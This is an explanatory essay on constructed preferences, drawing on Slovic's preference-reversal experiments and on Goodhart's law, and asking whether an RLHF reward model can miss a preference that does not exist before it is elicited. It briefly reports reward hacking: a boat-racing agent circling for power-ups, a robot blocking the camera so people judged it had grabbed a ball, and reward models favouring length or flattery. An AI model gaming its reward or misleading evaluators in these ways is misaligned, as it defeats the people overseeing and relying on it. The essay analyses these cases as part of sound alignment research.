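# Preferences constructed at elicitation and whether a proxy can miss them

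## Preferences, elicitation and reward models

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question about it, from whatever considerations the question makes salient. Psychologists of decision making developed the idea in opposition to an older assumption, standard in economics, that people have latent preferences, which exist before anyone asks and stay the same however the question is asked. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, a review of two decades of this research, borrows a comparison from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. Values might be like body temperature, which already exists but may be read with some bias, or like the multiplication table, which people simply know. People might also make up their values while answering, and Slovic concludes that they often do.

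Developers of AI chatbots collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. They then adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly. The score is a proxy, a measure that the developers optimize in place of what they want, and optimizing a proxy can go wrong. If people had no preference until somebody showed them the two answers, it is harder to say what real preference the reward model missed in such a failure.

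### Preference orderings and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". It differs from a judgment of a single thing ("X is good") and from a claim that X is better no matter who is judging. A person's comparisons over a set of options form a preference ordering if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, she ranks one at least as high as the other (ties are allowed). They are transitive if, whenever she ranks B at least as high as A and C at least as high as B, she also ranks C at least as high as A.

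Many philosophers doubt that a rational person must have complete preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) asks whether anyone should have to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Preferences can be incomplete in different ways. A person may simply not have thought about the options, and reflection would fill the gap in exactly one way. There may instead be several ways to fill it, with nothing settling beforehand which one she will take, which is roughly what one would expect wherever people construct their preferences. Or she may be unable to compare the options at all.

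A utility function u gives each option a number, so that u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when the person ranks B at least as high as A. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the ordering is complete and transitive. The numbers represent only the order, so their averages are meaningless. For example, a fifty-fifty gamble between options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while one between options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the options in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first's.

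Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to represent preferences with numbers whose distances are meaningful. Suppose someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she does not mind which she gets. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok therefore gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5.

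Both scales describe the same person, since the 1-to-5 scale is the 0-to-1 scale multiplied by 4 with 1 added. Utility is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, which means one can replace u with a·u + b, for any b and any positive a, just as one can replace Celsius with Fahrenheit. Every such scale preserves the ratios between differences (Bangkok's lead over Amsterdam is three times Cardiff's lead over Bangkok on both). But the zero and the unit are conventions, so one can't tell from the numbers how good a holiday is in absolute terms, or whether one person wants it more than another does.

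### Ways of asking

An elicitation procedure is a complete way of obtaining a preference. It includes the wording, the response format, the order of the questions, the options on show, the information given and the time allowed. Slovic's early experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein used simple gambles, for instance a 0.3 chance to win $16 and a 0.7 chance to lose $4. A researcher who wants to know how somebody values this gamble next to another has several response formats available:

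- Choice: show her both gambles and ask which she would play.
- Pricing: ask the most she would pay to play each one, or the least she would take for a ticket, and compare the amounts.
- Rating: ask how attractive each gamble is on a numbered scale.
- Ranking: ask her to put several gambles in order, best to worst.
- Matching: leave one figure in the other gamble blank and ask what would make the two equally good.

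Procedure invariance is the requirement that equivalent ways of asking yield the same preference order. For choice and pricing, "equivalent" has a precise sense. Say the lowest price at which someone would sell a gamble is $5. If her price and her choices express one preference, she will take the gamble over any sum below $5 and will take any sum above $5 over the gamble. Given transitivity, and given that she likes more money better than less, it follows that whichever of two gambles she prices higher is also the one she will choose. (Psychologists call the opposite pattern a preference reversal, and it is common.)

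The counterpart for wording is description invariance, which requires that redescribing the same options leave a person's preference order unchanged. A frame is a way of presenting a choice that does not change the options, such as giving an operation's survival rate as 90% or its death rate as 10%. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) report that people form different preferences under different frames of the same decision problem. Slovic points out that without stability across equivalent descriptions and equivalent procedures, one cannot represent a person's preferences as the maximization of utility. One function might still fit her choices and another her prices, but no single function would fit both.

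### From judgements to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a model towards qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a formula. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe it in two stages: developers train a reward model on pooled pairwise judgements from many crowdworkers, then optimize a language model against it. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on the method, explains why the developers ask for judgements at all. People can reliably tell which of two poems or explanations is better long before they could write the better one. In more detail, the process runs like this:

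1. The developers take a prompt and have a language model write two answers to it.
2. An annotator, working from written instructions, reads both answers and says which is better. The interface varies. Early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so that the annotator had to lean one way, while the public site Chatbot Arena let people declare a tie.
3. The developers usually reduce the judgement to a label on each answer, "chosen" or "rejected". Any record of how much better the winner was drops out.
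4. They train the reward model, which takes a prompt and one answer and returns a single number, r. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that chosen answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. The finished model can then score answers that no annotator has read.
5. They train the language model by reinforcement learning. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

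The fourth step needs a rule that connects scores to judgements. Developers generally use a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two answers A and B to the same prompt:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that annotators prefer A is 50%, and it approaches 100% as the gap r(A) − r(B) grows. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds that A is preferred. If annotators prefer A 75% of the time, for example, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1.

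Training penalizes the reward model more heavily for judgements to which it gave a lower probability. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the answer the annotator chose. It is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal and about 0.29 when the chosen answer leads by 1.1. Each judgement for A therefore raises A's score relative to B's, and each judgement for B lowers it. When there are three judgements for A to every one for B, these effects balance when A leads by 1.1.

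Giving each answer a single score also implies predictions about pairs nobody has compared. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the score gaps add up to 2.2, so the model must predict that A beats C 90% of the time.

Only differences in score matter here, so adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt has no effect. The unit of the score was a free choice in the holiday example, but the Bradley-Terry formula ties it to how often people pick one answer over the other. A tiny improvement that everyone notices therefore gets a bigger gap than a large one that people disagree about, and a 75% rate gives the same gap whether one annotator picks an answer three times out of four or three out of four annotators pick it.

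The function r takes only a prompt and an answer as inputs. It has no input for the instructions, the scale, the order of the answers on the screen or the other answer shown alongside. Anyone who treats the formula as an account of how annotators form judgements therefore assumes that each answer has a score before the annotator sees the question, that her comparison reflects those scores with some random error, and that the scores would have been the same if she had been asked differently. Lambert and colleagues list the premises underlying RLHF, including that human preferences exist and that all of them can be quantified and measured.

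The usual justification for a single score is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that a person can be represented as maximizing expected utility if their preferences satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Lambert thinks essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF. Annotators' preferences change during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, and can be cyclic on complex material.

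On a more modest reading, the formula only summarizes how often people choose each option under one procedure. This reading doesn't assume that people had scores for the options before they were asked, but it also gives no grounds for calling the result a measure of what people want in general. Training is the same on either reading, so a successful fit doesn't show which one is right.

### Goodhart's law

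In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version, which OpenAI quotes in a GPT-3-era post, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe the framework that most discussions of proxies assume. Each possible state s (for a chatbot, each possible answer) has a value G(s) according to the true goal and a value M(s) according to the proxy. Because G is not known well enough to act on, the optimizer keeps only the states where M(s) is at least some threshold c. A Goodhart effect occurs when this selection breaks down the statistical relationship between M and G.

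They distinguish four ways that can happen. The simplest, which they call regressional, needs only noise. Suppose M is G plus a random error, and G and the error are normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. An answer with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected true value of 2, because selecting for a high M selects for lucky errors as much as for quality. This happens with any inexact measure. In the extremal variant, optimization reaches states unlike those in which anyone checked the proxy, and the old relationship no longer holds there. In the causal variant, an intervention raises the measure but not the goal, as when a teacher alters grades without teaching anyone anything. The adversarial variant involves other agents with their own goals, as in the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect the reward for dead ones.

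OpenAI applied the same picture to reward models, with the reward model's score as the proxy. One way to optimize a score is to sample n answers and keep the highest-scoring one, so a larger n means stronger optimization. In settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically optimize about as strongly as picking the best of 60,000 answers before the true objective began to fall. Measuring this requires access to the true objective, and OpenAI deliberately set aside the possibility that human preferences themselves fail to measure what people care about. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise take the goal G as given. Neither work has to address where G comes from, or whether it would be the same function if it had been elicited differently.

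### One annotator and two answers

Suppose an annotator reads two answers to an adult who wants to learn the piano. Answer A is a dense practice plan, and answer B is shorter and encouraging. When she sees them side by side, she prefers A because B seems thin in comparison. When she rates the same answers separately, on different days, she gives A five points out of seven and B six, because A on its own seems like a chore.

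A developer can train on either record. The comparison goes in directly as a chosen and a rejected answer. The developer can also turn the ratings into pairs by setting a higher-rated answer against a lower-rated one, as the public dataset UltraFeedback does. A reward model that fits the comparison scores A above B, while one that fits the ratings scores B above A. The annotator has more information when she sees both answers, but a person using the chatbot will usually see only one. If she had a latent preference between A and B, at least one of the records is wrong, and the developer has to find out which. If she had none, the developer needs some other basis for deciding which record the reward model should match.

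## The argument that a proxy cannot miss a preference that does not yet exist

Suppose the annotator in the piano example had no preference between the dense plan (A) and the encouraging answer (B) until she read them. One can then argue that a reward model couldn't have got her preference wrong, because she had none to get wrong:

1. A proxy misses only if there is a target that it fails to match.
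2. The target of a reward model is the person's preference.
3. That preference does not exist until somebody elicits it.
4. So before elicitation there is nothing to miss, and afterwards there is only the answer that one procedure produced.

If an annotator picks response A over response B when she sees them side by side, and the reward model scores A above B, the model has matched everything there was to match. She rated B higher when asked in a different way, but the developer chose not to use that method. Someone who accepts this argument may still dislike the resulting chatbot, but can't blame the reward model for failing to capture what the annotator really wanted.

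### The case against true values

Some writers on AI safety hold a view close to premise 3. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five posts that began in 2021, Steiner denies that people have the kind of true values that Goodhart's law seems to require. He calls these values V and the proxy that an AI optimizes U (G and M in Manheim and Garrabrant's framework). He therefore rejects the argument that an AI learning U from human behaviour is bound, by Goodhart's law, to do things people don't like because U will never exactly equal V.

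An observer can't read V directly off a person. To infer it, she must first decide which physical system counts as the person, what to do when he says different things on different days, and how to extend his preferences to situations he has never been in. Steiner thinks that no single set of decisions is privileged, and that different sets give very different values. In the last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, he adds that several accounts of what someone wants can fit the same facts and all be acceptable, so one needn't treat them as rival guesses at a hidden truth.

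Psychologists gave a different reason for doubting latent preferences. Slovic was concerned with people whose answers change with the question, but an observer would face most of the decisions above even with someone who answered every question consistently. Sensitivity to the question still matters to Steiner, who calls a preference "competent" if attributing it to a person helps to predict what he does across a wide range of contexts. Suppose a man says he would rather have two bananas than one, but would have said otherwise if asked differently, or if he had read the arguments for and against in the opposite order. Attributing the preference to him then predicts little, however sincerely he states it.

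Steiner calls the usual comparison of a proxy with V "Absolute Goodhart". He wants to replace it with "Relative Goodhart", a comparison of one model of a person's values with other reasonable models, especially those that seem obvious when we talk about what the person wants. An AI goes wrong in this sense when it optimizes for one model and reaches an outcome that scores badly on the others.

The two pictures agree on easy cases. OpenAI once trained an AI to play a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. The AI found that it could score highly by driving in a circle and collecting the same three power-ups, crashing and on fire, without finishing the race. On any sensible interpretation, the programmers wanted the boat to finish, so the score misses their preference whether we compare it with their true values or with our ordinary understanding of what they wanted.

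The pictures differ when the models disagree. Steiner imagines ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine of them give a certain meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth gives it 1,000 out of 10. If one of the ten were correct and we had no idea which, the obvious thing would be to take the average, 101.8, and serve the meal. He thinks an AI should give more weight to the pessimistic models and leave the meal alone. Where the models disagree that much, he suspects, the whole notion of the person's preferences has broken down, and there is no hidden paradise to find. (A believer in V could reach the same advice by taking a score of 1,000 out of 10 as a sign that the tenth model is faulty.)

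Steiner rejects V but still thinks AI can go wrong. He even describes a failure that violates no ordinary preference. In his example, an AI comes across many cases in which people's moral intuitions are evenly balanced, and settles every one in favour of whichever option leads to the most paperclips. Any single decision is hard to fault, but the pattern seems bad. His explanation is that people also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about how an AI should interpret them and settle conflicts among their other preferences. This account is circular, because an AI would have to infer meta-preferences from what people say and do, just as it infers the rest. Steiner acknowledges and accepts the circularity in *Goodhart: Endgame*.

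### The reply that Goodhart's law only grants true values

One commenter on the first post replied that applying Goodhart's law to AI never required true values (V) to exist. The commenter took the law to be an impossibility result, and someone proving that a thing can't be done should assume as much as possible in its favour. The argument therefore assumes that people have a V and shows that proxies for it go wrong anyway. In the commenter's view, if people have no V, the problem is worse, or "different at the very least".

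The commenter also thought that Steiner had shown only that a good description of someone's values is hard to find, not that none exists. Steiner answered that he was mostly arguing against the naive picture, in which people have a utility function and we judge the AI by comparing its results with that function. He thought the big question was how to talk formally about misalignment without such a standard.

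The commenter is right that doing without V doesn't make it safe to optimize a proxy.

But the rest doesn't follow. An engineer might prove that a machine can't run forever even with frictionless bearings. Real bearings have friction, so her conclusion holds all the more, because "running forever" means the same thing with or without friction. In the argument from Goodhart's law, however, V is both a generous assumption, like the frictionless bearings, and the standard of failure. Without V, the claim that the AI does badly by V no longer describes anything, and the argument needs another standard, which could be the other models of a person's values or people's answers under some stated procedure.

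The problem then gets harder or easier depending on the standard. *Goodhart: Endgame* is fairly optimistic because, if there are no true values, an AI can aim for anywhere in the fuzzy region of values that we could reasonably attribute to people, rather than having to hit one tiny target.

A commenter in a later discussion argued that if there were no fact about what a person wants overall, there would be no fact about whether an AI is aligned with her, and so no alignment problem. The commenter thought there was a fact about what a person wants overall. This argument is the four-step argument in reverse and shares its weak point, the assumption that an AI can fail a person only by departing from what she wants overall.

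### Three kinds of miss

Premise 1 is hard to deny, but the target need not be a preference that already exists. Suppose a man guesses what his friend will order at a restaurant whose menu she hasn't seen. She has no order in mind when he guesses, but he can still be wrong.

A reward model can be wrong in the same way. In a same-procedure miss, it ranks outputs differently from how the same people would rank them under the same elicitation procedure. Suppose the annotator usually picks the longer of two answers, because the longer ones in the training data tend to contain more advice. The reward model learns to favour length and gives its highest score to answer C, which is A with every paragraph repeated. Shown A and C together, she would pick A nine times out of ten. By the Bradley-Terry formula, A's score should be higher than C's by ln 9, or about 2.2, but the reward model scores C higher.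 This is a miss even if she had no view about A and C beforehand, because there is still a fact about how she would answer.

Steiner makes a similar point about adversarial examples, which are inputs that exploit a model's mistakes. If we search for the image a classifier scores as most like a dog, we may get something that no person would label a dog. We can define that failure by how people label images, without mentioning people's true values.

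A proxy can make a same-procedure miss even when people give non-attitudes. Suppose an annotator has no opinion and picks whichever answer is on the left 80% of the time, while the developer randomizes the sides. Each answer is on the left half the time, so each wins 50% of the comparisons (half of 80% plus half of 20%). The two answers should therefore get equal scores, and a reward model that scores one far above the other mispredicts her choices.

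In a cross-procedure miss, the proxy matches the preference elicited by one procedure and conflicts with the preference elicited by another. For example, a reward model trained on the annotator's side-by-side comparison conflicts with her separate ratings. Anyone who calls this a failure has to give a reason for favouring the ratings.

Sometimes it is obvious why one way of asking is better than another. *Goodhart: Endgame* mentions an experiment in which people tried to train a robot to pick up a ball. The robot put its hand between the camera and the ball, and they wrongly judged that it had succeeded. A view from the side would presumably have changed their judgements. Showing them that view is a better way of asking because they wanted the robot to pick up the ball, and they could tell only from the side whether it had. They had this preference before anyone showed them a video. In the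 piano case, users see one answer at a time, which is a reason to favour the ratings even if the annotator had no latent preference between A and B.

This also weakens the last part of the argument, that after elicitation there is only one procedure's answer. A developer can ask again in another way, and may have good reason to trust one answer more than another.

A proxy makes a procedure-independent miss when it conflicts with a latent preference, whatever any elicitation procedure returns. For example, a piano student might rather hear that she plays badly than keep paying for lessons, but be too proud to admit it and choose the flattering answer however anyone asks. A reward model that favours flattery would fit all her answers but miss her preference. Premise 3 excludes only this kind of miss, because no other kind requires a latent preference. Such a miss is also very hard to establish,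 since none of her answers would reveal it.

### Values and reasons as the target

According to premise 2, the thing to match is a preference. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) agree that people construct their preferences, but argue that they construct them from more basic values and reasons. A preference only ranks one option above another. It leaves out the reasons, and without them we are unlikely to predict what someone would endorse when new options come along. The reasons involve concepts like honesty, helpfulness, humour and health, most of which both describe and evaluate a thing.

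They propose modelling a decision in three stages. First the person evaluates the options separately under each concept that matters to her. Then she commensurates, weighing these evaluations against one another to get an overall ordering. How she does this depends on the context, and she may leave some pairs unranked. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Finally she decides by acting on whatever ordering she has.

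This gives a reward model something to miss before the person has formed a preference. Suppose the annotator evaluates piano answers for thoroughness and for encouragement, each out of seven. A gets 6 and 2, B gets 3 and 5, and a curt, vague answer D gets 2 and 1. Let w be the weight she puts on thoroughness and 1 − w the weight on encouragement. The totals are then:

- A: 6w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 4w
- B: 3w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 2w
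- D: 2w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + w

A beats B if w is above 1/2 and loses if w is below it. Seeing the answers side by side might raise w, and reading each alone might lower it, which would explain why she favours A in one case and B in the other. But D comes last for every w from 0 to 1. A reward model that puts D first has therefore missed something about her, even if she has never compared D with anything.

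The example doesn't depend on the weights. D is worse than A and B on both counts, so a partial ordering that leaves A and B unranked is enough. This matters because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the assumption that people can always trade their values off against each other. The example doesn't show how much damage such a miss does, but separate work, such as Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines the conditions under which maximizing a proxy is harmful.

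The three stages are a proposal for modelling decisions, so they don't show that people's values are steadier than their preferences. If the annotator's judgement of A's thoroughness also changes with the question, one can make the original argument about her values too.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject premise 2 more directly. They think an AI system should meet normative standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. A chatbot that invents a reference would fall short of being a good assistant whether or not the user had a preference about references. But somebody still has to find out which standards people would agree to, and people's answers may depend on how the question is asked.

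### Four readings of "constructed"

Premise 3 is ambiguous, because people could construct a preference in several senses.

The person may have had no answer before she was asked. Suppose nobody has ever asked the annotator whether a practice plan should mention the history of the piano, and nothing she cares about bears on the question. She says yes if the wording suggests yes. Premise 3 is true of her, and a reward model can't conflict with a latent preference she doesn't have, but it can still mispredict what she would say under a given procedure.

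She may have had a vague answer before she was asked. Suppose she thinks a book of piano pieces is worth somewhere between $10 and $15, and says $12 when she has to name a figure. Only the exact figure is new. A proxy that values the book at $13 hasn't missed anything, but one that values it at $60 has. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several ways to represent incomplete preferences, including utility functions that give each option an interval instead of a single number.

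The annotator may have worked out her preference from fixed values and a fixed way of weighing them. If so, these determine which of two new answers she will prefer, and a reward model can get this wrong before she reads either. Similarly, 37 × 48 is 1,776 before anyone does the multiplication, so a calculator that displays 1,676 is already wrong. If her values are fixed but her weights vary with the question, premise 3 holds for A and B, whose order depends on the weights, but fails for A and D.

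Finally, the question may have changed a preference she already had. Say she preferred B until a form told her to list what each answer left out, and has preferred A ever since. Premise 3 is false here, because she had a preference before she saw the form. A reward model that learns from the form matches her new preference and misses her old one. This leaves open which preference should count, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that it becomes unclear what alignment with a person means once her preferences change.

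The argument therefore works fully only if people had no answer before they were asked, and had no values or settled way of weighing them that would have produced one. If their answers were vague or their weights vary, it works only for some pairs of options, and it fails if the question changed a preference they already had. Even when the argument works fully, it rules out only misses that don't depend on the procedure used to elicit the preference.

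A preference reversal is not enough to tell these cases apart. Someone who chooses one gamble but puts a higher price on the other might have no preference between them, or only a vague one. Or she might have firm views about chances and prizes, and give the prizes more weight when she names a price.

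## Evidence that people construct preferences when asked

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, set out to make people choose one gamble and put a higher price on another. In earlier work they had noticed that people's choices between gambles depended mostly on the chances of winning, while their prices depended mostly on the sums of money. So they paired a safe bet, which offered a high chance of a small prize, with a long shot, which offered a bigger prize at worse odds. One pair was:

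- Safe bet: a 0.99 chance to win $4 and a 0.01 chance to lose $1 (worth $3.95 on average).
- Long shot: a 0.33 chance to win $16 and a 0.67 chance to lose $2 (worth $3.94 on average).

In the first experiment, 173 students imagined playing the bets. They chose one bet from each pair and did about an hour of other work. Then they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each. Over six pairs, their answers fell out like this:

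| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

After choosing the safe bet, students priced the long shot higher five times out of six, and 127 of the 173 did so every time.

The participants don't seem to have been indifferent when they chose. They rated how strongly they preferred the chosen bet, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). When they chose the safe bet, their ratings averaged 3.10 if they later priced the long shot higher and 3.06 if they didn't.

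Carelessness doesn't explain the pattern either. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered a model in which people truly prefer the safe bet with probability p, and sometimes report the opposite of their true preference, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. Call the four shares in the table a and b (top row) and c and d (bottom row). The error rates then cancel out:

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

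The right-hand side is about 0.29, but p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, so no combination of p and error rates can produce the table.

A second experiment asked 66 students for the most they would pay to play each bet, instead of the least they would sell it for. The predicted reversal fell to 27% of answers, against 13% for the opposite one. Expected utility theory can allow some reversals with buying prices, because paying for a bet changes what one ends up with if one wins or loses. It allows none with selling prices, which is where reversals were most common. (They also appeared in a small third experiment, in which students played for money.)

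### Overpricing, underpricing and intransitivity

Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $5. Either her preferences are circular, or at least one of her prices isn't the amount of cash she would value the same as the bet. The second case violates procedure invariance.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these possibilities in 1990, in a study that Slovic summarizes. They had people choose between each bet and a sum of cash, and looked at the cases where the cash fell between the two prices. If the cash is $4.50, the person above can answer in four ways:

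| Her choices | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|
| The long shot over $4.50, and $4.50 over the safe bet | Her choices run in a circle | About 10% |
| $4.50 over either bet | She overpriced the long shot | Nearly two thirds |
| Either bet over $4.50 | She underpriced the safe bet | Under 10% |
| The safe bet over $4.50, and $4.50 over the long shot | She did both | The rest |

Most reversals therefore came from people who named a high price for the long shot and then accepted a lower offer.

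"Overpriced" here only means "priced above what her choices imply". Slovic points out that the label doesn't make her choices her true preference. If we took her price as the standard, the same answers would show that she undervalues the long shot when she chooses.

### Choosing and matching

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), found a similar conflict without gambles. In one problem, road-safety programme X would cut yearly casualties to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and programme Y would cut them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. When people chose between them, 67% chose X.

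Other groups did the same problem as a matching task, filling in one missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive. Someone who wrote $40 million for the missing cost of X would presumably reject X at $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% of those who did the matching task preferred X.

X costs $43 million more than Y and prevents 70 more casualties, which is about $614,000 per additional casualty prevented. Most of the choosers acted as if preventing a casualty was worth at least that much, while nearly all the matchers acted as if it was worth less.

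In an older experiment, published in 1975, Slovic found the conflict within individuals. People first matched pairs of options so that they seemed equally good, and in a later session chose between them. If the options had been equal, we would expect the choices to look random. Instead, people tended to choose the option that was better on the more important attribute, such as a typist's quality of work. The more important attribute counts for more in choosing than in matching, which Tversky and colleagues call the prominence effect.

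### A change of frame and an added option

Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 disease problem changes the frame but not the response format. People imagined an outbreak expected to kill 600. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In that group, 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them took the certain option.

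Each person answered only one version, so the experiment couldn't show any individual switching. But if the two groups were alike, at least half the people (72% minus 22%) would have chosen the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second. Kahneman and Tversky explain the shift by saying that people treat lives saved as gains and deaths as losses, and tend to avoid risks with gains and take them with losses.

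In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people and replicated the effect, at about half its original size. The two frames may not be equivalent, though, since a reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200".

Simonson and Tversky offered people a choice between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. When another group could also choose a second, less attractive pen, only 2% chose it, but 46% took the elegant one. If each option had a fixed value, adding the second pen could lower the elegant pen's share but not raise it. Simonson and Tversky suggest that an option becomes more appealing when it compares well with another in the set. They also found that people favour options in the middle of a range over those at the ends.

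### Weights that depend on the response format

The contingent weighting model explains reversals between choices and prices by letting the weight of each attribute vary with the way of asking. For a simple bet with probability P of winning X dollars, people rank bets by:

- log P + α log X when they choose
- log P + β log X when they name a price

A larger α or β means that the size of the prize counts for more. *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice* (Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, 1990) reports that β was larger than α for 87% of the 179 people for whom researchers estimated both numbers.

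For example, a safe bet might offer a 35/36 chance of $4 and a long shot an 11/36 chance of $16. The safe bet ranks higher whenever the weight on the prize is below log(35/11) / log(16/4), or about 0.83. Someone whose weight on the prize is α = 0.7 when choosing and β = 1 when pricing therefore chooses the safe bet but puts a higher price on the long shot.

The model also predicts that she will overprice the long shot much more than the safe bet, in line with the main finding of the 1990 decomposition. With β = 1, she prices the safe bet at $3.89 and the long shot at $4.89. Her choices imply that she would swap the safe bet for anything above $3.84 and the long shot for anything above $2.94, so she overprices the safe bet by five cents and the long shot by almost two dollars. In general, the log of the ratio of her price to the value her choices imply is proportional to log P, so the overpricing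 is slight for near-certain bets and large for unlikely ones.

Lichtenstein and Slovic had already found signs in their second experiment that people weigh a bet's features differently when pricing bets than when choosing between them. When the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safe bet's, more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but there was almost no correlation with which bet they chose (−0.03). The amounts they could lose affected their choices but not their prices.

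### Compatibility between the format and the attribute

The model doesn't explain why β is larger than α. Slovic and colleagues propose that people give more weight to an attribute when it is expressed in the same terms as the answer. Turning a probability into dollars takes extra mental work, and being asked for dollars draws attention to dollar amounts. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students defended his price for a bet by noting that it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was far below one half, he said he hadn't been thinking about the odds.

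If this is right, prizes that aren't money should produce fewer reversals. Slovic and colleagues had 248 students evaluate some bets for cash and others for cinema passes, holidays or a restaurant dinner. The students chose the safe bet about equally often (63% for cash and 66% for other prizes), but priced it higher in 33% of the cash pairs, compared with 54% of the others. Reversals fell from 41% with cash to 24% with other prizes.

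Compatibility should also produce reversals when there is no risk, as long as the options involve money. In four pairs of delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, people chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but priced it higher only 25% of the time.

Pricing also differs from choosing in that people price options one at a time but compare them when they choose. To test whether this was the cause, the researchers had a new group rate the attractiveness of each payment, also one at a time. This group rated the earlier payment higher 76% of the time, in agreement with the choices.

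Compatibility doesn't explain everything, however. In another experiment, 200 people evaluated pairs of bets by choosing, by pricing, and by filling in either a missing probability or a missing prize. The share of answers that favoured the safe bet was:

- 76% when they chose
- 73% when they filled in a probability
- just under 50% when they filled in a prize
- 37% when they named a price

As compatibility predicts, the safe bet did better when people answered in probabilities than when they answered in dollars. People choosing between bets answer in neither unit, so their preference for the safe bet should have fallen between the two matching results. It did not, so Slovic and colleagues concluded that the prominence effect was also at work, with probability as the more important attribute. They adopted this explanation only after seeing the result.

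Researchers disagree about what causes the prominence effect. Tversky and colleagues suggest that picking the option that is best on the most important attribute is easier than working out a trade-off, and easier to justify. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, attribute it to a broader difference between qualitative and quantitative tasks. According to *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences*, the effect depends on whether people are trying to tell options apart or to make them equal.

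### The order of internal questions

Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan developed query theory to explain why people ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. On this theory, someone setting a price answers a series of questions in her head, one at a time, such as why she should own the thing and why she shouldn't. She thinks of more answers to the earlier questions, partly because those answers make it harder to remember answers to the later ones. Sellers tend to start with the reasons for owning, and buyers with the reasons against.

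Say a woman who owns a mug wants at least $7 for it, but would have paid at most $3 if she didn't own it. She would then prefer the mug to $5 if she owned it, and the $5 to the mug if she didn't. Her ranking of the two depends on which question she asked herself first.

To test the theory, the experimenters had people list their thoughts in order and scored each list from −1 (every reason against owning came first) to 1 (every reason for owning came first). Sellers scored 0.62 and buyers 0.26, so both groups tended to list reasons for owning first, though buyers did so less strongly. The better evidence is that the gap between selling and buying prices shrank or disappeared when the experimenters had people begin with the question they would normally have left until later.

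### Slovic's conclusion and the biased-response reading

Slovic concludes from results like these that people often construct a preference on the spot rather than read it from a "master list". For example, they may start from a number and adjust it, go with the most important attribute, or ignore whatever the options have in common. Slovic applies this view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. In one study he cites, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% of them reversed their preference between choosing and pricing.

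A preference reversal doesn't by itself show that people construct preferences when asked. If a person's choice and her price both reflected one ordering, they would agree, so at least one of them doesn't reflect it, but the other might. Slovic compares choosing to weighing two objects against each other on a pan balance, and matching to weighing each one separately on a sliding scale. If the balance and the scale gave different results for which of two stones was heavier, we would suspect a faulty instrument rather than conclude that the stones had no weight.

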